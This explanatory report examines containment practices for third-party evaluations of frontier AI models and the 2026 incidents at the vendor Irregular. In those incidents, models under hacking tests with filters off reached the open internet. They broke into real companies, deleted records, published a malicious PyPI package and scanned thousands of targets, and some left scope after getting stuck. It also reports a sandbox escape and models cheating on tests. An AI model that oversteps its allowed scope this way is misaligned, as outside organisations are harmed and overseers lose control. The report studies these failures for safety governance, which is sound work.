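# Whether frontier AI labs apply standard containment practices to third-party evaluators

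## How outside companies test frontier models

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Before releasing a model, they test whether it could, for example, help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. They give part of that work to outsiders, called third-party evaluators. The evaluators get the model before the public does, often with some of its protections switched off, and often test it on computers that the lab does not operate.

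All of this assumes that a model's actions during a test affect only the test environment. In 2026 that assumption failed several times. The most widespread case involved a single vendor, where models from four labs broke into real systems, as Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. Security engineers ordinarily prevent or limit such accidents by blocking outgoing network traffic to unapproved destinations, checking that the test environment is closed, telling people quickly when something gets out, and keeping a shared record of what went wrong. Whether labs and evaluators do these things is hard to judge without knowing who runs which part of a test.

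### Why labs bring in outsiders, and whom

Outside testing is partly about trust, because a lab that tests its own model has an interest in the result. Rishi Sunak, who created Britain's AI Security Institute as prime minister, said in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework." The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the labs' own industry body, also expects outside assessments to build confidence in safety claims and to add independent methods and expertise. Anthropic also uses outside partners for a more practical reason, explaining in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that they supply a wider variety of test environments and scenarios than its own staff could build.

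Outside assessors' independence has limits. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all of its outside assessors, though some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. It also says that it has them sign non-disclosure agreements and that it reviews and approves what they publish.

Some of the evaluators are commercial vendors. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is the vendor at the centre of the 2026 failures. It is a security company that builds hacking tests for AI models, and its *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* names OpenAI and Anthropic as users. Irregular has continued to test models since the failures, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers the flagship model that OpenAI began rolling out in September 2026.

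Some outside testers are research groups founded as non-profits. METR estimates the longest tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their testers or underperform on purpose. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), both groups have had access to its models' reasoning traces (records of intermediate reasoning during a test) since GPT-5.

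Governments also run evaluators. The Indian Express reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has roughly 100 staff and £360 million in public funding. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. AISI argues that state bodies can draw on national security expertise that private testers lack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a voluntary agreement under which CAISI has tested the company's models for cyber and chemical-biological capabilities. Voluntary agreements do not guarantee access. In September 2026, UK AISI wrote that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. A month later, a British minister announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access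 to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

### One test from start to finish

A capture-the-flag test is a hacking exercise in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Irregular described one of its more elaborate scenarios in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The model plays the assistant of a malicious employee at a medium-sized company who wants data from a production database. It has to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection.

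The lab first gives the evaluator access, normally through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Most outside evaluators can query the model and read its answers, sometimes with its reasoning, but cannot look inside it, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The model stays with the lab, which decides which version the evaluator can use and for how long. Access can be brief. For example, Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

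The vendor builds the target, a simulated company with machines, accounts, documents and a network. It invents the company's name and, in Irregular's case, typically checks that no real company or website already uses it. The vendor also needs a harness, the software that lets the model act. The model writes a command, the harness runs it on a real computer and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. The model can therefore run in the lab's data centre while its commands run on the vendor's machine and reach whatever that machine can reach. If that includes systems outside the test, containment can fail without the model copying itself anywhere.

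In these tests, the vendor's network settings determined what the machine could reach. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that the isolation controls had not been configured and that his company fixed them the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*.

For each challenge, the model then gets a prompt with a goal, details of the environment and instructions for its tools, such as one that runs shell commands, according to Irregular's description of its testing platform. In the tests that Anthropic reviewed, Anthropic's evaluation prompt told the model that there was no internet access. The target's name came from Irregular, and the internal addresses pointed into Irregular's network, so Anthropic was describing a network that Irregular had built.

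Before a release, Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one older model for comparison, typically within about 48 to 72 hours. Challenges are repeated because a model may solve one on the first attempt and fail on the next. AISI averaged ten runs per task for older models and five for newer ones. A single run can last hundreds of turns. Scoring is automatic to keep human judgement out of the result, so nobody has to read a transcript to get it. The flag is a random string that nobody could guess, and a run counts as a success if the string appears anywhere in the model's commands, their output or its answers.

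Finally, the vendor reports success rates and its view of where the model did well or badly, and the lab puts a summary in the system card, the document it publishes with a new model. Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Its later *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that GPT-5.5 solved all the single-skill challenges. Neither write-up describes how the vendor closed off the network, and leaving this out was normal. OpenAI's playbook, published two months before the first of these failures became public, lists what an evaluation report should disclose. The list covers the claim under test, the harness, the budget and checks on whether the score is valid, but not containment.

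The table compares how control was divided in Irregular's tests of Anthropic's models and in a UK AISI test of an OpenAI model, which OpenAI (2026) described in August.

| Part of the test | Anthropic's models at Irregular | OpenAI's model at UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Safeguards | Off, so that Anthropic could measure full capability | UK AISI disabled the cyber filters |
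| Machines and target network | Irregular | UK AISI |
| Internet connection | Irregular; open by mistake | UK AISI; open on purpose |
| Prompt | Anthropic, with the target's name from Irregular | UK AISI, as far as the account shows |
| Logs | Both companies reviewed records of the runs | UK AISI, whose monitoring raised the alarm |

A lab that hires a testing vendor depends on infrastructure that it often cannot inspect. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* makes this point by comparison with ordinary penetration tests, in which a company pays specialists to attack its own systems. Penetration test contracts name the targets, list the systems that are off limits and set stop conditions. Both sides agree to these terms on the assumption that the test environment behaves as they expect.

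Before the summer of 2026, some security concerns about outside testing focused on risks from the evaluators. When Charnock and colleagues considered the security risks of giving evaluators deeper access, they discussed leaks of the lab's secrets and evaluators misusing a model. The remedies they list, such as non-disclosure agreements and temporary accounts, protect the lab from the evaluator but do little to protect a stranger whose website the model finds by accident.

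### Why labs switch safeguards off

Labs train public models to refuse harmful requests. They also use classifiers, which can detect and block dangerous requests and answers, and monitoring, which can catch patterns of misuse. Testing with reduced safeguards usually means removing the classifiers and monitoring. In Anthropic's runs, the classifiers and the usual misuse monitoring were off, but the safety training stayed in place. Labs sometimes go further and provide a "helpful-only" model, which they have trained to answer any request, harmful or not.

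Testers need access to a model without its filters to measure what it can do. If a filter stops the model halfway through an attack, the tester learns that the filter works but not what the model could have done. Filters can fail and users find ways around them, so a lab needs to know the model's unfiltered abilities when deciding how strong its protections should be. For this reason, OpenAI has let cyber and biosafety testers try its models both with and without the mitigations. This is a good argument for unfiltered access, and the 2026 failures do not refute it.

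Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did in Irregular's tests, and writes that running without them "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The models still had their safety training, but this was a weak substitute because a capture-the-flag prompt is an instruction to attack. A model trained to refuse attacks on real companies will still attack one that it believes is part of the exercise. When the filters are off and the task calls for intrusion, the test environment is the main protection for outside computers.

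In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of one of the company's own test environments. That November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. Sandboxing means running software in a computing environment meant to isolate it from other systems. The company also said that it now monitors these models in most of the settings where they run.

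### The four practices

A containment failure is any case in which a model under test acts on systems outside the test. If the model defeats a barrier to do so, the failure is called a sandbox escape. In the failures at Irregular, the connection was open, so there was no barrier to defeat. Four practices are relevant to both kinds of failure.

- Default-deny egress means blocking all outgoing network traffic (egress) except to destinations on an allowlist, a list of addresses that someone has expressly permitted. A shop's card terminal that can contact the payment processor and nothing else works this way.
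- Isolation verification means testing, before and during a run, that the environment is as closed as its designers intended, much as a night guard tries the door handles and does not go by the floor plan.
- Escape notification means telling the lab, the vendor, affected outsiders, other customers and authorities that a containment failure has happened. The everyday equivalent is the letter that a company sends after losing its customers' data.
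- A shared incident register is a record of containment failures that several organisations contribute to and can read, like the databases in which pilots report near misses.

Whoever runs the network is responsible for blocking traffic, so in a vendor's test that is the vendor. A lab could carry out the verification itself, but only if the vendor gave it access. Whoever notices a problem first starts the notification, and in 2026 that was sometimes the lab and sometimes the evaluator. Keeping a shared register takes more than one organization.

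Real attackers use the internet, and Irregular argues that some test scenarios are less realistic without controlled access to it. An evaluator may therefore leave a connection open on purpose rather than through carelessness.

### Three levels of evidence

The evidence for claims about these practices varies widely in strength. Written rules, such as contract terms, regulations and company policies, are the weakest evidence of what actually happens because they show only what people should do, and sometimes they are vague even about that. For example, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what this means in practice.

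A company's own statements are more direct evidence of what it does or did. They are the only public source for most of what happens inside a vendor's network, and they deserve some weight, particularly when the company is admitting a mistake. But the company also chooses what to leave out. In August 2026 a reporter asked Irregular whether the flaw had affected customers beyond the three already known, and a spokesperson would not go into details, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. In September, Google confirmed that it was a fourth affected customer.

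An independent check of containment requires someone without a stake in the result to examine the machines, logs or transcripts. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it was discussing such a review with METR, which would have access to all transcripts and be able to query the models involved. The announcement itself is a company statement, and only METR's findings would count as an independent check. An outside evaluation of a model, such as Irregular's evaluation of GPT-5.5, does not check containment either, because its results are evidence about the model and not about the network it ran on.

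AISI, a public body, reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened its internet controls and begun monitoring evaluations in real time, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI is independent of the labs whose models it tests, but this account of its own network is self-reported.

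## Which containment rules exist in writing

When the 2026 failures happened, evaluators had no widely shared written standard for keeping a model inside a test. An industry body, a think tank, one of the labs and several governments had written guidance on outside testing, but it was mostly about preventing evaluators from leaking or losing a lab's secrets and preventing badly run tests from producing misleading scores. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted after the failures on 31 August, is the closest thing to a containment standard. It includes a set of practices that the company asks its outside testing partners to follow, but it covers only two of the four practices in any detail.

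A lab can follow a standard only if someone has written down what to do precisely enough for others to check. Most guidance on outside testing describes what companies already do or recommends what they might do, so it is hard to show that any of them has followed or broken it.

### Guidance from before the failures

The Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report on third-party assessments draws on what its member firms do or have considered doing. The Forum presents the result as current practice "rather than prescribed standards, especially as they do not exist at this time". For security, it expects assessors to handle data strictly, keep to confidentiality agreements and control who can see sensitive material. These measures all protect information that passes from the lab to the evaluator.

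In one sentence of its report, the Forum comes closer to containment, saying that outside assessors should give "sufficient security guarantees", particularly when a lab lets them use a model with fewer safety mitigations than the public version. The Forum does not specify what the guarantees should cover. On a generous reading they could include a sealed network, but elsewhere the Forum discusses security in terms of training data, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and intellectual property. It lists secure environments for testing dangerous capabilities and a way of accrediting assessors among the things the field still has to develop. The Forum also does not attribute practices to particular companies, so its report cannot show what members such as Google, Meta and Microsoft ask of their own evaluators.

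In the United States, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that houses CAISI. The document was an initial public draft for voluntary adoption, so labs were not required to follow it. Its stated aims are to make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible.

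CAISI has also examined how models use their tools during tests, again out of concern for accurate scores. It built software to search its old transcripts for cheating and found several cases on coding and hacking tests. A model that looks up the answer has not shown that it can solve the problem, so preventing cheating is a good reason to close the network. Containment is a stronger reason, because an evaluator who discovers cheating a week later can discard the run and repeat it, but nobody can undo a break-in.

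*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) focuses more on security than any other document from before the failures. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published it with support from Google in May 2026, two months before Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular began disclosing what had happened in Irregular's tests. Drawing on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, the paper reports that no shared international standard existed for giving outsiders access to frontier models, that access decisions were ad hoc, and that security expectations were inconsistent.

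The framework sorts the dangers of outside access into seven categories, including theft of the model, tampering with it, stolen login details and accounts that stay open after a test has ended. Hurel and colleagues also describe "model misbehaviour", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, but they largely set it aside and concentrate on what people do, whether deliberately or by accident. A misconfigured network fits their definition of an accident, which also allows for an AI system exploiting the mistake. But the controls they propose for accidents are meant to stop sensitive information about the model from leaking, and do not address a model that attacks someone else's website.

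Hurel and colleagues recommend "no-export environments" for evaluators who can reach a model's weights. These closely resemble containment, but their purpose is to stop anyone from copying the weights out. Hurel and colleagues also want evaluators to pass a security assessment before they get access. This would examine the organisation rather than each test scenario, so a vendor could pass even if one of its scenarios had an open internet connection.

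Hurel and colleagues' advice on incidents is more useful for containment. They suggest that contracts should require notification when someone accidentally exposes sensitive material or steals an evaluator's credentials. A lab could extend such a clause to cover a model that escapes. They also propose a trial in which companies share information about security incidents, including those from outside testing. They would prefer a coalition that includes more than the companies, and cite the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism as a model. This is the clearest proposal for anything like a shared register in the guidance from before the failures, although they had threats to access in mind.

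The framework also divides responsibility in a way that suits protecting a model that stays on the developer's servers, but not running a hacking test at a vendor. It makes the developer responsible for every technical control, and makes most of the procedural and contractual ones a joint responsibility. In such a test, the vendor runs the network, but the framework gives no one in particular the job of making sure the network is closed.

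Later the same month, OpenAI published a playbook to help third-party evaluators produce results that readers can trust. It discusses internet access mainly because a model that can browse may find the answers. It also warns about broken tasks, such as those with missing files or unreliable services, because a model that cannot finish them looks less capable than it is. Three months later, Anthropic gave a different reason for checking that tasks work: a model that cannot complete its task often looks for another way, and may leave the intended scope while looking. Fixing broken tasks to make measurements accurate can therefore also help with containment. OpenAI phrased its advice as recommendations and requests to evaluators, and the playbook contains no clause on containing the model or on reporting or recording an escape.

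In July 2026, governments addressed outside evaluators directly in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of nine countries, including Britain and the United States, and the European Union. The document covers only automatically graded tests that somebody else has already built. It excludes "agentic" evaluations, in which a model uses tools and works through long tasks, as in the hacking tests where containment failed.

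Even so, in a passage about cheating, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to disable internet access where a test does not need it, set up sandboxes carefully and scan transcripts with software. Security is mentioned only in the glossary, where the definition of sandboxing describes it as keeping an AI agent from affecting the rest of the system. The network refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and several research papers for more on configuring sandboxes, so that American draft may well go further on the subject than its stated aims suggest.

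Following the network's advice would probably not have been enough to prevent the failures at Irregular. Irregular had already meant those tests to run without internet access, but it lacked a check that would have shown the connection was open. The network's document does not include such a check. It recommends small trial runs before a full evaluation to catch bugs and confirm that the results look reasonable, but a test with an open connection could pass both checks.

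These documents may simply assume ordinary sandboxing. Security engineers have long isolated dangerous software as a matter of routine, and Hurel and colleagues urged AI evaluators to learn more from cybersecurity specialists. But the documents leave open who should confirm that a vendor's network is closed.

### Promises made in August 2026

On 4 August, after its models had reached the internet in tests at Irregular and UK AISI, OpenAI promised to review how it handles third-party testing "in the coming weeks". The review would cover how the company identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees on their scope and decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It would also cover what OpenAI expects from evaluators on isolation, credentials, monitoring and stopping a run, as well as clearer procedures for reporting incidents. Rules on all these points would cover blocking traffic,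 notification and probably verification, but OpenAI did not list a shared register.

In the same post, OpenAI said that it would bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other labs to strengthen shared practices for high-risk tests. This promise may be more valuable than the review, since a vendor with several customers would rather follow one set of rules than a separate set for each. OpenAI did not commit to publishing the outcome of either the review or the meetings, so it could keep both promises without outsiders being able to tell.

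According to OpenAI, the vendor Irregular was also preparing a white paper on best practices for containment and for running cyber evaluations securely. OpenAI intended to take part and to help make the findings available to others. The white paper does not seem to have come out by December 2026.

Irregular published a post-mortem of its own failure on 14 August, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). By October, according to SC Media, it had also described further work on documenting its test setups, sharing forensic evidence and rechecking its environments. These accounts may be accurate, but they do not give other vendors anything to comply with, as the white paper was meant to.

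### Anthropic's practices of 31 August

Unlike the earlier guidance, Anthropic's practices are about containing the model. Anthropic says its big security drive in spring 2026 had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". After the failures, it paused outside cyber evaluations of its pre-release models. It then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the new practices. That wording covers government institutes as well as commercial vendors.

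By default, a cyber evaluation should run in a sandbox with no internet access and no outside connection except to the model's own API. Evaluators should verify this before every evaluation. Before the runs begin, they should also have the model try to escape, under close human supervision, and confirm that the challenge is solvable. During a run, a monitor should watch for activity outside the agreed scope and, if it finds any, alert a human and end the exercise. Anthropic also wants prompts to state network limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

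An outsider could check much of this by testing whether a connection to anything except the model's API works and by looking for the vendor's record of verifying the configuration before a given run. The Forum's phrase "sufficient security guarantees" includes no comparable detail to test.

The practices have some significant limits:

- They apply in full wherever partners run cyber-related evaluations with their own harnesses, sandboxes or agents. An evaluator who gives a model tools and asks it to plan a biology experiment would seem to fall outside them, even with the same open connection.
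- They do not apply to customers who use models with safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5.
- They did not yet cover partners who use Claude Mythos 5 for purposes other than evaluation, although that model also runs without cyber safeguards. Anthropic said that it was developing companion practices for them.
- They allow internet access when an evaluation needs it. For pre-release models, Anthropic and the evaluator then work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its declared scope.

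The internet exception, though reasonable on its face, covers the type of test that went wrong at UK AISI, where the institute had deliberately opened the connection. Anthropic sets no threshold for "reliably", so protection in such a test depends on a judgement the lab and the evaluator make together in private.

The practices are weakest on what happens after an escape. Anthropic writes that the monitor should alert "a human" but does not specify who. The published text does not require the evaluator to notify Anthropic, other labs that use the same test environment, or the owner of a system that the model has broken into. It also does not mention a shared register. This gap is strange because Anthropic wrote the document after a single vendor's mistake had affected several labs. Private contracts may fill the gap, and Irregular did notify OpenAI and the affected outsiders.

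Anthropic "asked" its partners to commit to the practices, which use "should" throughout and "ideally" in places. It has some leverage over partners because it decides who gets to test its unreleased models. Anthropic writes that it has resumed external cyber evaluations "with these practices in place", which suggests that partners had to accept them to continue. In the post, Anthropic does not say what would happen to a partner that refused, or that agreed and then broke the terms. Nor does it name any organisation that has committed or describe any audit of compliance. The independent review that Anthropic planned with METR concerns the incidents, not whether partners now follow the practices.

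Anthropic adds that it is "adhering to them internally as well". The same post reports that when Anthropic searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that its models had used. None had led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic was still working on the misconfigurations at the end of August, so it had evidently adopted the rule about verified sandboxes before all of its own were in order.

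### What could make a rule binding

A lab can bind a vendor most directly through their contract. In a commentary, SC Media argues that current testing contracts cover the particular engagement and should also cover the infrastructure underneath it. It suggests that buyers consider whether a vendor that discovered a misconfigured harness three months after a test could tell each customer if its runs had used the faulty configuration. A contractual right to that answer would amount to a notification rule that the customer could enforce. Labs and vendors seldom publish their contracts, so some may already have agreed to stricter terms than anything in print.

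European law has more force than any of the guidance, but its provisions on outside evaluation mostly serve purposes other than containment. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them and test them against attack. Hurel and colleagues explain that signatories to the accompanying code of practice commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". The code also requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A lab could satisfy all these provisions and still send its model to a vendor with an open network.

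Evaluators can also set containment rules for themselves. After its own incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to tightening its internet controls, monitoring runs live and reassessing the design of its tests before resuming them. On 1 October 2026, it announced that it could resume most of its evaluation activity. Neither OpenAI's playbook nor the international network's document has a consequence for noncompliance comparable to AISI's pause.

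Australia's government published *Securing AI testing environments* on its cyber security website, apparently in November 2026. This was months after the failures at Irregular, so the guidance could not have influenced how those tests were run. It also does not bind labs and vendors in other countries, although they are free to adopt it.

The table shows which of the four practices each main document includes. "No" means the document has no such provision for a model that gets out of a test. The table leaves out the Australian guidance, private contracts, and any separate rules that Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, xAI or the Chinese labs may have for their outside testers.

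| Document | Blocking outgoing traffic | Verifying isolation | Notifying people of an escape | Shared register | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, August 2025 | No | No | No | No | Describes members' practices |
| CAISI, draft NIST AI 800-2, early 2026 | Not a stated aim | Not a stated aim | Not a stated aim | Not a stated aim | Draft for voluntary use |
| Hurel and colleagues, May 2026 | Only to protect model weights | Assesses the evaluator, not the test environment | Only for exposed information and stolen credentials | Proposes a trial of incident sharing | Recommendations |
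| OpenAI, playbook, May 2026 | No | No | No | No | Recommendations |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, July 2026 | Where internet is not essential, to prevent cheating | No | No | No | Voluntary best practice |
| OpenAI, promised review, August 2026 | To be reviewed | Isolation to be reviewed | To be reviewed | No | Company promise |
| Anthropic, practices, August 2026 | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, before every evaluation | Alert to "a human" only | No | Request to testing partners |

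## The 2026 containment failures at a shared vendor

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into outside organisations' systems during hacking tests built by Irregular. The models reached those systems through an internet connection that had been left open by mistake. These cases are separate from UK AISI's incident and from OpenAI's own sandbox escape in July, when its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

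The four labs have disclosed very different amounts about these failures. Anthropic has described individual runs at length, OpenAI wrote a few paragraphs about its case, and most of the public information about Meta and Google comes from their replies to reporters. Any account of the failures will therefore be mostly about Anthropic's models, which does not mean they behaved worse than the others.

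### What happened at each lab

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in six runs, a run being one attempt by a model at one challenge. Four of the runs were by Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked the same real company each time. The company had a website under the name that Irregular had made up for its fictional target. The model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July post had described this incident's impact as the most serious of the three but had not mentioned any deletions.

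In the second incident, which involved a single run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model obtained credentials from that system and used them to get into the company's database. According to Anthropic, the model did not know the company existed when it published the package.

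In the third incident, a model that Anthropic uses for internal research scanned roughly 9,000 internet targets in a single run and got into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the system as real. In July, Anthropic counted three affected organisations, one for each incident. That count excludes the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the PyPI package.

In September, Anthropic raised its total to four incidents in seven runs. Its first review had missed a January run in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. After a preliminary look, the company considers this incident no more severe than the others. The July post had dated the earliest incidents to April, so the problem at Irregular began at least three months earlier than Anthropic had thought.

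OpenAI reported one affected website on 4 August. As in the Opus 4.7 runs, the fictional target's name matched a real domain. The model got into the site and operated it using credentials found there. Irregular had found no impact beyond the site's own data, but its audit was unfinished. OpenAI did not say which model was involved or how many runs there were. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models in Irregular's tests, but OpenAI's post names that model only in connection with UK AISI.

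Meta's case became public a day later. According to Reuters' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing, The Information reports* (2026), the model was Muse Spark 1.1, and it changed the internal systems of an unnamed company. Meta confirmed the general account in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network*, which blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving one of its models internet access. By late August, Meta had still not confirmed which model was involved, as The Blaze noted. Meta also promised a "full retrospective once we have all the facts", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*, but does not seem to have published one by December 2026.

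Google confirmed its own case on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. One company had the same name as the fictional target. When the model searched the web for that name, it also found login details for other companies in public repositories and used them. Google says the model stopped in all three cases. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that the model reportedly took no information.

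| Lab | Model | Runs | Outside organisations entered | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, early version | 1 | More than one; no figure given | Misconfiguration left internet access open |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 1 | The same, plus a matching name |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | 1, plus other systems that ran the package | Misconfiguration left internet access open |
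| Anthropic | Internal research model | 1 | 1 | Misconfiguration left internet access open |
| OpenAI | Not named | Not disclosed | 1 | Misconfiguration, plus a matching name |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1, according to The Information | Not disclosed | 1 | Misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | Gemini | Not disclosed | 3 | Unintended internet access, plus a matching name in one case |

Leaving out the January run, the labs' figures add up to eight affected organisations. The real number is probably lower, because Irregular says that models from a few of its customers targeted the same real domain. If all four labs' models broke into the company behind that domain, and the other victims were all different, the total falls to five. That company is little known and, by Irregular's account, lacked several common security practices.

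### How a closed test came to be open

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chain of events began with a prompt that ruled out internet access. The models had a starting target, but according to Anthropic, none of the prompts in its four incidents specified which systems were in scope or limited where the model could search. This would have mattered much less on a closed network, where the models could not have reached outside systems.

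The machines, however, had live internet access and lacked default-deny egress. Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, blamed human error and time pressure for isolation controls that "were not set up as they were intended for the specific tests", according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. This seems to imply that a test machine at Irregular could reach the internet unless someone blocked it. When traffic is blocked by default, a forgotten setting leaves the machine with too little access, so something in the test stops working and an engineer investigates. Here the forgotten setting left too much access, and the tests kept working, so nothing prompted anyone to check.

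It is less clear what kind of mistake this was. Anthropic's July post attributes the open connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" in one part and to a misconfiguration in another. Lahav combined the two in November, speaking of "a misunderstanding due to an error". The remedy depends on which it was. If Irregular meant to close the network, a check before each run would have caught the mistake. But if some of its engineers thought the test was supposed to have internet access, they could have run the same check and seen nothing wrong. Lahav's wording suggests a slip, but Irregular also plans to agree each test's setup and assumptions more clearly with its customers, which suggests that communication was part of the problem.

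There was also no verification that the test environment was isolated. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until Anthropic checked in July. Anthropic concedes that carefully validating every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Most runs stayed inside the simulation even though the connection was open. In several of the runs that left it, the model had first got stuck. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, then discovered that it could reach a real company with the same name. The research model could not reach its target and looked for alternatives online.

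The matching name explains only some of the break-ins. Mythos 5 and the research model did their damage in scenarios that didn't involve the name, so a better name check would not have stopped them. Irregular's account of how it missed the match is also muddled. Irregular blames human oversight, says that the real domain was not widely known, and warns that new domains can come to overlap with a fictional name after a test has been designed. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that these are three different explanations and that only one can apply to this test. Irregular proposes rechecking names continuously, which would directly address only the problem of new domains.

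Nobody stopped the runs. Anthropic's seven runs each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for a person to step in if anyone had been watching. Isolation verification is supposed to continue during a run. Anthropic says real-time log monitoring is one of the measures that would have exposed the problem earlier, and that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

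Irregular replies that such tests are hard to monitor because the logs are full of attacks by design, existing tools flag legitimate attacks too, and the real break-ins usually came hundreds of turns into a run. This is a fair point about software that tries to judge what a model is doing, but a weaker defence for a test that is supposed to have no internet connection, since any traffic to an outside address is then a fault, whatever its content.

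There was also no escape notification or shared register, but neither could have helped until somebody noticed an escape. Anthropic did not find the January run until August, and in the meantime its own models and Google's had broken into more companies through tests at the same vendor. If someone had caught the January run when it happened and told Irregular's other customers, the later break-ins might never have happened. Once Irregular knew, it told OpenAI about related incidents at other labs, which is part of what a register would do, though only for Irregular's customers. The break-ins stretched from January to at least May, so Lahav's same-day fix can only have come on the day Irregular learned of them.

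Anthropic has largely admitted that outsiders had little protection apart from the network settings. In July it wrote that several further measures, by both itself and Irregular, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. In September it wrote that the safeguards on its public models would "add a layer of defense these incidents lacked". Anthropic tested the cyber classifiers it uses with Claude Fable 5 and found that they would have blocked all three incidents it had reported in July. Without those classifiers, the main barrier was the network settings, and neither company had confirmed that they were in place.

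### One issue or several

In its post-mortem of 14 August, Irregular says that the disclosures that followed Anthropic's all concern "the same underlying issue", which came from a single evaluation scenario, and that they "are not materially separate incidents". Anthropic, however, says that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario.

Both statements could be partly right. If OpenAI, Meta and Google all ran their models on the scenario with the matching name, their disclosures trace back to the same setup as Anthropic's Opus 4.7 runs. The Blaze accepts this point. But the open connection cannot have been confined to that scenario, because Mythos 5 and the research model reached the internet from two others. Irregular's post focuses on the scenario with the matching name and says little about the rest. It also says that "most" of the issues it found were due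 to internet access controls, but doesn't describe the others.

Irregular reports that it disabled the affected evaluation, and mentions only one. Disabling it would be enough if only that scenario was faulty. But if the fault lay in how Irregular set up its network more generally, customers who never ran that scenario may have been exposed too.

Irregular has never published the total number of incidents. Its post-mortem describes them as "a few interactions" and "a handful of cases", and the only figure it gives is that they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Nobody outside the company can calculate the total without knowing how many simulations it ran. Woodward told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He also complained that an outside reader could not falsify anything in the post, which has no dates, no named people responsible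 for the fixes and no criteria for checking them. Irregular's assurance that it had no evidence of a breach of "a customer's systems" also drew criticism. Its customers are the AI labs, so the statement is probably true, but it does not cover the companies that the models broke into.

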